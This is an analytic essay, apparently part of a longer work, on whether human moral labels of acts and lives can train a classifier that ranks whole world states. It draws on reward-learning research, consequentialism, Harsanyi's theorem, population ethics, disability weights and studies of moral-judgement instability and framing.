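The assumption that labels reflect advantages has so far rested on examples like the soldier and the passenger. Engineers who train reward models usually assume instead that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the reward in each and tends to prefer the one with the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, favour a different model, in which people prefer the clip with less regret. A clip's regret is the amount by which the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available, so it equals the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

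Their example is a task in which an agent loses one point at every step. Two clips of two steps each total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. In one clip the agent does the best it can, while in the other its choices reduce its long-run total by four points. The regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first clip, since σ(4) is 0.98, and most readers would presumably prefer it too.

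The human evidence comes from a 2022 study by Knox and largely the same colleagues. They report that the regret model gave a higher probability to people's actual preferences and needed fewer labels to learn from them. They do not claim that the model describes everyone, and the experiments in the 2023 paper use preferences that a computer generated from the regret model. Still, regret seems to fit moral labels even more naturally than it fits clips of a moving agent, because we rarely blame a doctor whose patient dies after the best possible treatment.

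If people do respond to regret, an engineer who assumes summed reward will fit an advantage function to their preferences and mistake it for a reward. If the fit is exact, an agent that maximises the total will still choose the best acts, because the best act in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. It will even learn faster, because the immediate score contains everything it needs to know. But the value of every state is now 0. This is the reshaping in which Φ equals the old V, and in the example it sets both the country at peace and the country at war to 0. On this account, learning perfectly from act labels would remove the differences in state value that the proposal relies on.

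A function learned from finite data is never exact, and small errors can change which outcomes an agent prefers. Adding a constant to all scores does not affect the comparisons, so training may leave the best act in each situation with a score slightly above or below zero. Suppose it is 0.1 too high everywhere. An agent that treats the score as reward will then value an endless peace and an endless war at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 each, and will prefer either one to a process that ends, which is worth 0. If the scores are 0.1 too low, both are worth −1, and the agent will prefer the process that ends. Knox and colleagues tested this bias on 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that took the act with the highest score with one that treated the scores as rewards to accumulate. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the direction of the bias correctly predicted which would do better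 in 73 of those 75.

In their tiny grid worlds, a preference for finishing or not finishing a maze is harmless. In a system that judges the future of a civilisation, an accidental preference for continuing or ending it would be one of the most serious errors possible. The researchers partly corrected the bias by adding to the training data some steps that follow the end of the task and earn no reward. This moved the best scores closer to zero, but not all the way. Choosing the highest-scoring act directly avoids the bias entirely, because adding the same constant to every act's score doesn't change which act scores highest. But this method relies on approval of single acts and gives up on judging outcomes.

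The paper applies the same interpretation to chatbots. Developers of ChatGPT and similar systems train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies, then treat each reply as a separate choice and ignore later turns. This makes good sense if the reward model's scores are advantages, but it is hard to justify if they are rewards, which are supposed to accumulate over a conversation.

### The right, the good and killing one to save five

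Moral philosophers draw a similar line between the right, which concerns the acts a person may perform, and the good, which concerns how desirable outcomes are. Consequentialists connect the two by holding that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Verdicts from consistent consequentialists would at least favour acts with better outcomes, but most people are not consistent consequentialists. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) observe in *Deontological ethics* that common-sense morality includes special obligations to particular people, permissions to do less than the best, and constraints on what we may do to others.

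Constraints are the hardest case for the proposal. Suppose five murderers will each kill someone unless you kill one innocent person yourself. Many people would label your killing "bad". A classifier that took this label as evidence about outcomes would rank a world with one killing below a world with five, which hardly any of those raters believe. A person can hold that you must not kill the one and still hope, as a distant bystander, that only one person died. If the outcomes are worth −1 and −5, the raters' verdict makes sense only if the act of killing carries a penalty of more than 4 on top of its result. The second rater is therefore less strange than the example made them look, because a great many people do think the act of killing is wrong apart from its result, even if they don't think this about war.

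Some philosophers reply that one can always write the penalty into the outcome, a technique called consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for it, which is to build whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory into the consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, then the fact that someone has broken a promise is itself a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that consequence outweighs all others. The new theory gives the same verdicts on acts as the old one, with a different account of which outcomes are good.

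This doesn't yet deal with the five murderers, because five killings contain more of the bad feature than one. The usual solution makes value relative to the agent. Relative to each agent, her own killing of someone is worse than five killings by other people. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the corresponding treatment of lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that constraints are more plausible in this form than as limits on the pursuit of the good. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, had already concluded that whether a theory gives everyone the same aims matters more than whether it is consequentialist.

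Brown thinks the solution gives up too much. In one world you violate somebody's rights and I violate nobody's, and in another our roles are reversed. I should choose the first and you should choose the second, so no single ranking of the two worlds produces both verdicts. The solution therefore needs a separate good for each agent. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) disputes this and defends a view in which agents assess states from a first-person standpoint, so that a shared theory of value can still include constraints. One standing objection listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the reconstructed theories are gimmicky.

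The proposal has a problem whether or not consequentializing works. If it works, people with different rankings of worlds can agree about every act. If it fails, some common moral views imply no ranking at all. If it works only with agent-relative value, a classifier that gives each world a single score has to score it relative to a particular agent. A ranking relative to the AI could place a world in which the AI lies once below one in which humans lie a thousand times. Such a ranking may be a good guide to the AI's conduct but a poor measure of how good the world is.

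### Labelling choices between whole worlds

The best answer to these arguments is that bringing about a world is also an act. We could ask raters whether a person should press a button that brings about P or one that brings about W. If they choose P, surely they have ranked P above W.

Brown provides a theorem that supports this answer. Suppose we have verdicts on every choice that any agent could face among any finite set of worlds. They fit exactly one complete ranking of worlds if, and only if, they meet three conditions:

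- Agent neutrality: the same worlds are right to choose whoever is choosing.
- No dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is never right in a choice that also includes x.

We can then get the ranking from the choices between pairs. World x is at least as good as world y whenever x is a right choice from the two. So verdicts on acts can determine the value of states if the acts are of this very special kind.

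Everyday labels probably break the third condition, because people call acts good when they are only good enough. Suppose an act is acceptable if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would. If the available worlds have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the world at 100 is acceptable and the world at 80 is not. If the world at 120 is replaced with one at 60, the threshold drops to 80, and the world at 80 becomes acceptable even though the world at 100 is still available. Raters who think this way have no single ranking in Brown's sense. To fix this, step 2 of the proposal would have to change so that raters are always asked which world is best to choose, not whether a choice is "good".

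Inferring values from the choice of button also requires assuming that neither press is better in itself. With the reshaped rewards from the table, and a potential of 0 for the person at the buttons, pressing P earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the act itself, plus 0.9 × 1 for what follows, or 9 in total. Pressing W earns 1.8. The second rater therefore also chooses P, despite valuing W more highly as a state. Brown avoids the issue by counting the act as part of the world that results from it, so the act has no separate reward. But a predicted world state, such as a description of a society in 2100, leaves out most of the history that led to it.

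Even then, the verdicts don't determine a single agent-relative ranking. Brown proves that if one such ranking fits all the verdicts, so do others, since nobody ever has to choose between a world as it is for me and a world as it is for you. He doesn't mention reward shaping, but this resembles the freedom to choose Φ, because in both cases the relative value of two things can change without changing any verdict if nobody ever has to choose between them.

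With these repairs the answer works logically, but it gives up the proposal's main attraction, the hope that labels on small, familiar acts would supply the judgement of world states. Raters now have to judge the world states themselves, even though the labels are nominally about acts. As Brown admits, some of the required choices could never arise, such as a choice whose options include a world where the chooser never existed. Judging others requires a rule for adding up welfare across people, which no verdict on a single wallet contains. There may still be good reasons to collect labels on choices between worlds, but a large set of labels on everyday acts can't replace them.

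### Preferences in the world as people have left it

Besides labels, the current state of the world is evidence about which states people value. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and the shortest path would knock over a vase. No one has told it to protect the vase, but the vase is standing in a room where Alice walks about every day. She would have broken it by now if she had wanted to, and would probably have knocked it over if she hadn't cared about it. A basket of apples beside a tree likewise suggests that someone wants apples picked, since someone must have put them there.

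Reward Learning by Simulating the Past treats the current state s₀ as the result of a person acting on an unknown reward for some number of steps. The algorithm adds up the probabilities, under a candidate reward, of all the pasts that end in s₀, then adjusts the reward to maximize this total. States that take effort to maintain, such as an intact vase in a busy room, provide strong evidence about what the person wants, while dust on the vase provides almost none because it settles regardless.

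The present state of the room is evidence about the value of states in a way that act labels are not, but it is still ambiguous. It is a product of past behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. We would learn more from a full record of Alice's movements than from the room. The robot benefits from assuming that her reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and from having an accurate model of how the room works. The demonstrations are small grid worlds, and in one of them the vase is so far from Alice's usual route that the robot learns very little from finding it intact.

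Shah and Krasheninnikov also point out that the inferred reward can conflict with what a person asks for. If Alice's room is a mess, the algorithm will not conclude that she wants it clean, even when she has just told the robot to tidy up. They added the two rewards with an adjustable weight, and suggested that a better robot would ask her. The problem is far worse at the scale of a society. Wars and slums often took a lot of work to produce, but they came from many people with conflicting aims, whereas the algorithm models one person achieving what she wants. A world without war or dissent has never existed, so there is no record of people preserving it or tearing it down from which to infer its value.

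## From single cases to whole populations

One life is much easier to judge than a civilisation. Raters could therefore rate how well each person's life would go in a given world state, and a formula could combine those ratings into a rating of the whole state. For a fixed group of people, a theorem from welfare economics appears to provide such a formula.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what follows if a society's preferences are as coherent as a rational person's and also respect the preferences of its members. His setting has n people, a set of possible states, and lotteries over those states, such as a coin toss between peace and war. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

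- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Person i assigns a utility uᵢ(x) to every state x, and values a coin toss between x and y at ½uᵢ(x) + ½uᵢ(y).
- The social ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, with some function U.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

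U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 10 and 0 in state x, 0 and 10 in state y, and 5 each in state z. A coin toss between x and y gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and z. Society must then be indifferent too, so U(z) = ½U(x) + ½U(y). If the states include every possible combination of utilities, the same reasoning applies to every mixture, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies all the resulting equations.

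Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but later authors have proved the result in several other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a decision-maker who violates the Pareto principle only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A person's choices between lotteries fix their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 would not change anything she does. Somebody has to decide how a gain for Ann compares with a gain for Ben. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, under which swapping people's places never changes a state's rank, and this makes the weights equal. States x, y and z then tie, even though Ben has nothing in x. Anyone who thinks z is better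 because it is fairer has to reject one of the assumptions or argue that the utilities leave out something that matters.

The theorem also requires everyone to agree about probabilities, a condition that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes as implicit. Suppose two countries each value winning a war at 10, losing it at −20 and peace at 0, and each is 90% sure of winning. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from fighting, so both prefer war. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will sum to −10 if they fight and 0 if they don't. The sum therefore favours peace, even though both countries prefer war.

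Harsanyi's theorem still helps the proposal. If raters can put individual lives on a common scale and they accept his assumptions, adding up the values of those lives is the only coherent way to rank states with the same people in them.

### Worlds with different numbers of people

Total and average welfare rank every pair of equal-sized populations alike, because the total is just the average multiplied by the number of people. They can disagree as soon as the sizes differ. Compare a world of 10 billion people at welfare 50, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, with a world of 1 trillion people at welfare 1:

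| Rule | 10 billion people at 50 | 1 trillion people at 1 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 500 billion | 1 trillion | the larger |
| Average welfare | 50 | 1 | the smaller |
| Total, minus 1 for each person | 490 billion | 0 | the smaller |

Under the rule in the last row, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds 1. Infinitely many rules rank equal-sized populations the same way, since we can add any function of population size to the total without changing those rankings. Similarly, a potential can change the value of states without changing which acts are best. We can't use labels about wallets and umbrellas to tell these rules apart because the acts don't change how many people exist. Having a child does, but people usually judge that decision by its effects on the parents and the child.

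The total rule implies that, however many people there are and however excellent their lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Parfit found it unacceptable and most philosophers seem to agree, but it has been surprisingly hard to avoid.

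Parfit's mere addition paradox shows why. It starts with 10 billion people at welfare 50 and adds another 10 billion at welfare 10, who live far away and harm nobody. This doesn't seem to make the world worse, since the newcomers have lives worth living. The next step brings everyone to 31. This seems a clear improvement, because it removes the inequality and raises both the total and the average, which was 30. Twenty billion people at 31 should then be better than 10 billion at 50, or at least no worse. Repeating the two steps with lives of lower and lower welfare leads to an enormous population in which everyone has a welfare of about 1.

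### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

A few philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so a proof that it is unavoidable would not trouble them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore starts from a weaker requirement. He proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better.
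- General non-extreme priority: a slight gain for one person does not justify bringing a sufficiently large number of people down from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss for one of the best-off people is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some amount of suffering so bad that adding it to the world is no better than adding any number of people with lives worth living.
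- Weak quality addition: it is at least as good to add some number of people with excellent lives as to add some number of people who suffer horribly together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The familiar rules for ranking populations each fail at least one condition. The total rule breaks weak quality addition, because a billion people at −100 and a trillion at 1 sum to 900 billion, which is more than the 500 billion for 10 billion people at 50. The average rule breaks weak non-sadism. If ten people have welfare 50, adding one person at −10 leaves an average of about 45, while adding a hundred people at 10 leaves about 14, so the rule ranks adding the person who suffers as better. Subtracting 1 from each person's welfare before summing also breaks weak non-sadism, because 300 people at 0.5 then count for −150, which is worse than the −101 for one person at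 −100.

The proof repeats small trade-offs until they add up to a large one. Non-elitism concerns a slight loss for one person, but applying it repeatedly implies that, with enough people, having everyone at welfare 2 is at least as good as having a few people at 100 and the rest at 1. By weak non-sadism, adding the people at 1 to the few at 100 is at least as good as adding some terrible suffering. So having everyone at 2 is at least as good as having the few at 100 together with the suffering, and by egalitarian dominance having everyone at 3 is better still. Arrhenius shows that applying the conditions about priority and quality repeatedly, in a similar way, contradicts this ranking. He had already proved a related result in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), that any welfare-based ranking that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive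 consequences.

The original proof assumes that a finite series of slight steps connects a wretched life to an excellent one. Someone could block it by holding that certain goods matter more than any quantity of lesser ones, so that the repeated trade-offs stop being acceptable somewhere in the middle. Real acts have uncertain outcomes, though, and philosophers have proved a version of the theorem for risky prospects that doesn't need this assumption.

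A classifier that gives every population a single score ranks them all, so it must violate at least one of the five conditions. If raters' labels respect every condition, no set of scores can match all the labels. Training will still produce a classifier, because the algorithm minimizes total loss and doesn't need to match every label. Which condition the classifier violates may depend on how many examples of each kind are in the training set, which is a poor basis for deciding which one to give up.

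A defender could reply that real decisions seldom involve a trillion people. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the actual facts of climate change, all the rival rankings favour the same policy. That would be reassuring for climate policy, but less so for a system that compares every future it can bring about, because some of those futures will differ greatly in population.

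### Harmless acts that add up

Adding up judgements of single acts can go wrong even when the population is fixed and everyone agrees how to count welfare. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. In another version, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

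Suppose severe pain counts as 1 and every turn adds 0.001. Each torturer in the second version adds 0.001 to the pain of a thousand people, for a total of 1, the same as in the first version. A rater who considers the victims one by one may round each 0.001 to 0 and label the act harmless. A classifier trained on such labels would give each of the thousand presses a harm of 0, for a total of 0, when the true total is 1,000. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

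Greenhouse gas emissions are a similar case. A rater would probably approve of someone driving across the country to see a sick aunt, whether the world had a thousand cars or a billion. We could add the number of cars to the description, but the rater would then need to know what a billion cars do to the climate and judge how bad that is, which is already a judgement about a world state.

In other cases the effects don't simply add, so even perfectly precise labels would mislead. One customer withdrawing her savings does a bank no harm, but a thousand doing so on the same morning may ruin it. Similarly, the world government that has ended dissent might have done so through millions of decisions, each no worse than an editor rejecting a dull letter. Combinations can also be better than their parts. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each present a one-sided case, which would be a fault in a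 judge, but the trial is fairer because both do it.

### Moral views that separate at the extremes

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives a more general reason to doubt that agreement about ordinary cases will extend to extreme ones. He notes that people with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, yet the person with the strongest grip is rarely the one with the strongest arms. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

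Alexander compares learning the word "happy" to training a classifier. A child hears that a rich man with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. She can't learn from these examples whether happiness is satisfaction with life or pleasant feelings, because the rich man has both and the prisoner has neither. She will still have an opinion if asked whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, and another child taught with the same examples may have the opposite one.

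Alexander thinks moral views work this way too. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of individual rights all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But given unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, the believer might devote all of time to hymns, and the defender of rights might abolish most of the state. Alexander admits that the comparison with strength fails here, because a man with the world's strongest grip at least has good arms, while a utilitarian's best world may be an abomination to a believer. He prefers to compare moral views to train lines that share a track through the city and then leave for different towns.

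Suppose one person scores a society as 0.9 × safety + 0.1 × freedom and another as 0.1 × safety + 0.9 × freedom. They both give 6 to a society that has 6 of each. The world government, with 10 for safety and 0 for freedom, gets 9 from the first person and 1 from the second. If safety and freedom rise and fall together in all the labelled cases, we cannot tell from the labels which formula a rater uses, and the rater may not know either. Alexander says that he intuitively tries to follow all the lines at once, so every extreme destination seems repugnant to him.

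*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, by Alexey Guzey, argues that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated even in ordinary lives, since the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity. If so, happiness is a bad example of measures that agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. But the moral argument doesn't depend on that example, and a conflict within ordinary cases would at least show up in the labels.

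A reader of the essay suggests scaling several moral scoring functions so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the plan whose lowest expected score is highest. In the example, the world government's lowest score is 1 and the ordinary society's is 6, so the system keeps the ordinary society. This cautious rule seems a sensible way to use classifiers that disagree, but it works only if at least one function gives a low score to whatever is terrible, and a single eccentric function can block a real improvement. Another reader would rather avoid the extrapolation by keeping the world within the range where our moral habits work.

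Alexander limits the problem to people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. Those who believe in independent moral facts can follow those facts. The problem still applies to the proposal, because even if such facts exist, a classifier learns from what raters say about them.

### Disability weights

The most successful attempt to build population totals from judgements about individuals comes from public health. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's people lose to each disease and injury. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

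DALYs = deaths × remaining years of life expectancy + people living with a condition × its disability weight

The weight is 0 for full health and 1 for a loss of health equivalent to death. If a million people live for a year with a condition of weight 0.2, the total loss is 200,000 DALYs, the same as from 5,000 deaths that each occur 40 years early.

In 1996 the weights came from a panel of ten health experts, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the public instead for *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 took part online. Respondents read short, non-medical descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. The researchers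 turned these choices into scores for 220 health states, much as engineers train a reward model from comparisons, but with a normal distribution in place of σ. When two states' scores differ by 1, the predicted share of people choosing the healthier state is 84%.

Such scores have no zero and no connection to death, so Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents to compare health programmes. A person who sees equal benefit in preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition treats that condition as 0.2 times as bad as death (1,000/5,000). The researchers used answers about 30 states to fit a line between the comparison scores and ln(w/(1 − w)), where w is the weight. They then used this line to convert the scores for all 220 states into weights between 0 and 1. Mild anaemia received a weight of 0.005, severe multiple sclerosis 0.71 and acute schizophrenia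 0.76.

The answers were very similar across countries. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The correlation between the highly educated online sample and the Tanzanian one, which had the least schooling, was 0.89. Later rounds added surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* shows that the 2021 edition of the study applied the same weights to every age, sex and place, so small judgements by ordinary people feed into totals for the whole world.

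However, two sets of weights can correlate highly and still differ greatly. If every weight in one country were twice as high as in another, the correlation would be perfect. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, repeated the survey with 37,318 people. The resulting weights correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two.

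| Health state | Global weight (2013) | Japanese weight |
|---|---|---|
| Severe long-term effects of stroke | 0.552 | 0.550 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | 0.571 | 0.278 |
| Shingles | 0.058 | 0.181 |
| Moderate acute infection | 0.051 | 0.424 |
| Severe acute infection | 0.133 | 0.242 |

In the Japanese figures, a moderate infection even ranks as worse than a severe one, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. When the researchers showed respondents the same pair of people twice, 21.6% changed their answer.

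The questions about whole programmes worked much less well. The share of Japanese respondents who chose to prevent illness over 1,000 deaths stayed near 50%, however severe the illness was. Nomura and colleagues had to discard these answers and use the earlier international data to set their scale. People could say which of two individuals was healthier, but their answers about thousands of people gave almost no information. Salomon and colleagues had not asked their household samples the programme questions, so the agreement across countries doesn't extend to how people trade off illness against death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) used only paired comparisons and set the scale by a statistical method.

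The weights also depend on how conditions are described. Complete hearing loss received a weight of only 0.033, and Salomon and colleagues suspected that the descriptions of severe hearing loss had left out consequences such as anxiety and depression. For later surveys, researchers added social isolation to the description of more severe hearing loss and made similar changes elsewhere, and the weights moved in the expected direction. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the older set to about 0.20, perhaps because people now judged who was healthier rather than whose life was going better. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) questioned whether global weights represent poorer communities, and surveyed one in Cape Town to find out.

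Despite these faults, the method works well enough to be useful because the extrapolation is modest. The 220 states form 24,090 possible pairs, but they all involve the same few kinds of loss, such as pain, immobility or confusion, so a score fitted to some pairs can predict others. Going from one patient to a million then requires only multiplication, because each case of back pain is the same sort of thing.

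The multiplication relies on a rule that did not come from the survey answers. Early editions of the study gave extra weight to some ages and less weight to future years, according to Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. Its estimates since 2010 have done neither. The researchers had to make these choices themselves, because comparing two patients could not settle them. Turner and colleagues add that DALYs lack a formal derivation. The quality-adjusted life year, a related measure, has one, but it requires people to be indifferent between one extra year of life for certain and an even chance of two or none. Studies of such gambles consistently find that people are not indifferent.

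World states in general have no short list of dimensions and no accepted way to add them up. The freedom to object, unlike pain or immobility, depends on how people treat one another, so a survey of separate lives could miss it. The world government would have the same DALY total as a free society with equally healthy citizens. The total also measures losses only among people who exist. That suits a health ministry choosing between vaccines, but minimizing the total would be a disastrous goal for a powerful AI, because the surest way to reduce the burden of disease to zero is to have no people.

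## Whether people can label civilisation-scale outcomes consistently

If no formula turns judgements of single lives into a value for a whole society, the remaining option is to ask raters to judge descriptions of whole societies. Their answers could be inconsistent in four ways. A rater may call the same description good today and bad next week. Two raters may disagree. Raters may answer differently when the same outcome is worded differently. And their answers may hardly change when the outcome becomes a hundred times larger.

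Some of these failures are more serious than others. A rater's changes from week to week are mostly noise, which averaging reduces. When raters disagree with each other, the classifier ends up estimating the share of raters who hold each view. The effects of wording and size tend to push most raters in the same direction, so they add to the shared bias, which more labels won't remove.

### The same rater on another day

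Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The larger of the two studies described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight. The researchers recruited 82 people for it and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. The smaller study, which analysed 19 people, had similar results.

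Three of the repeated pairs were easy. Over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). That is close to the 21.6% who changed their answer in the Japanese survey of health states. Only five of the 52 participants answered consistently on all six pairs.

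Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the hard pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, and found that participants switched more often when the two patients were closer to a tie on those weights.

If the switches are random, repeating the question is an easy fix. The majority of five answers from the person with 86% stability will match her usual answer about 98% of the time. Repetition helps less if people change how they decide, and some evidence suggests they do, because statistical models fitted to different sessions with the same person made noticeably different predictions. Comparisons between whole societies may also produce more close calls than comparisons between patients, since each society will be better in some large respect. The world government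 is safer but less free, and a rater who cares about both safety and freedom could easily waver.

### Raters against each other

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in studies of kidney allocation, even under controlled designs. Interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) partly explain this. Some participants thought younger patients should come first, while others called this discrimination. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered, but their reasons included urgency, the suffering that years of dialysis involve, and fairness to those who had waited longest. People with these different reasons will label most pairs of patients alike, but they may disagree about a patient who has waited ten years in fairly good health, and their earlier labels would not reveal this.

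In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In the first American sample, 69% of 185 people answered "bad", as did 70% of 143 Chinese participants and 66% of 251 people in a second American sample. Between 21% and 27% answered "neither", and 7% to 9% answered "good". The results were similar in the two countries, but even on a question this simple, about a third of the participants in each disagreed with the majority, which is much less agreement than there was on the easy kidney pairs.

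### The same outcome in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a classic experiment on how wording affects choices in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

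For the Many Labs project of 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated the problem in 36 samples, with more than 6,000 people in all, and found an effect about half the original size. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions describe different outcomes. In his experiments, the effect vanished when the text said "exactly 200". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that it persisted when they made the numbers unambiguous. If Mandel is right, careful wording can protect the labels from this effect. Otherwise, the label on any risky plan depends partly on whether whoever describes it counts survivors or deaths.

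Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is closer to a choice between worlds. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and you believe they are real while connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a study by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants refused to plug in. For decades philosophers treated such refusals as nearly conclusive evidence that reality has value beyond the pleasure it brings.

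Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question by telling 72 American undergraduates that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave it. Only 13% chose reality when told that their real life was in a prison, but this is not a fair reversal of Nozick's case, since few people want to go to prison. When the students learned nothing about their real life, or learned that it was luxurious, still only about half chose to leave. Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% picked the machine for her. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, which raised the share choosing pleasure from 29% to 53%, although the encyclopedia's article argues that a pill leaves one's perception of the world intact, which makes it a different question.

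The usual explanation is status quo bias, a preference for however things already are. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since anyone who enters or leaves the machine gives up the friends and plans she has known. But it is a problem for the proposal because all raters live in the same world. If everyone favours the arrangements they grew up with, every label will be biased in the same direction, and people who had grown up under the world government might call it good and our own society bad. Choosing better-trained raters would probably not help much. In a study by Guido Löhr, philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine and were only slightly more consistent than other people.

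### What a short description leaves out

People also change the scenario they are asked to judge, as responses to Nozick's experience machine show. Of those who refused to plug in, 34% rejected something the story stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others refused because of duties to their families, which Nozick had told readers to ignore.

A rater labels a description d, but the proposal requires the value of a state s. Many states fit any one description, so her label reflects an average over the states she imagines, which is the sum over s of P(s given d) × v(s). Two raters with the same values can therefore label the same description differently. Suppose the description is "a world government has ended war and dissent", and both raters value such a world at 6 if dissent ended because people were content and at −9 if it ended because critics were imprisoned.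 The first rater thinks contentment is the explanation with probability 0.7, so her average is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 9 = 1.5 and she labels the description "good". The second thinks imprisonment is the explanation with probability 0.7, so her average is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 9 = −4.5 and she labels it "bad".

People imagine details that a description leaves out, even when it is of human extinction. Participants in surveys by Coleman and colleagues split about evenly between imagining a sudden end and a gradual one, and most assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. A label of "bad" may therefore mostly reflect the suffering rather than the absence of future people.

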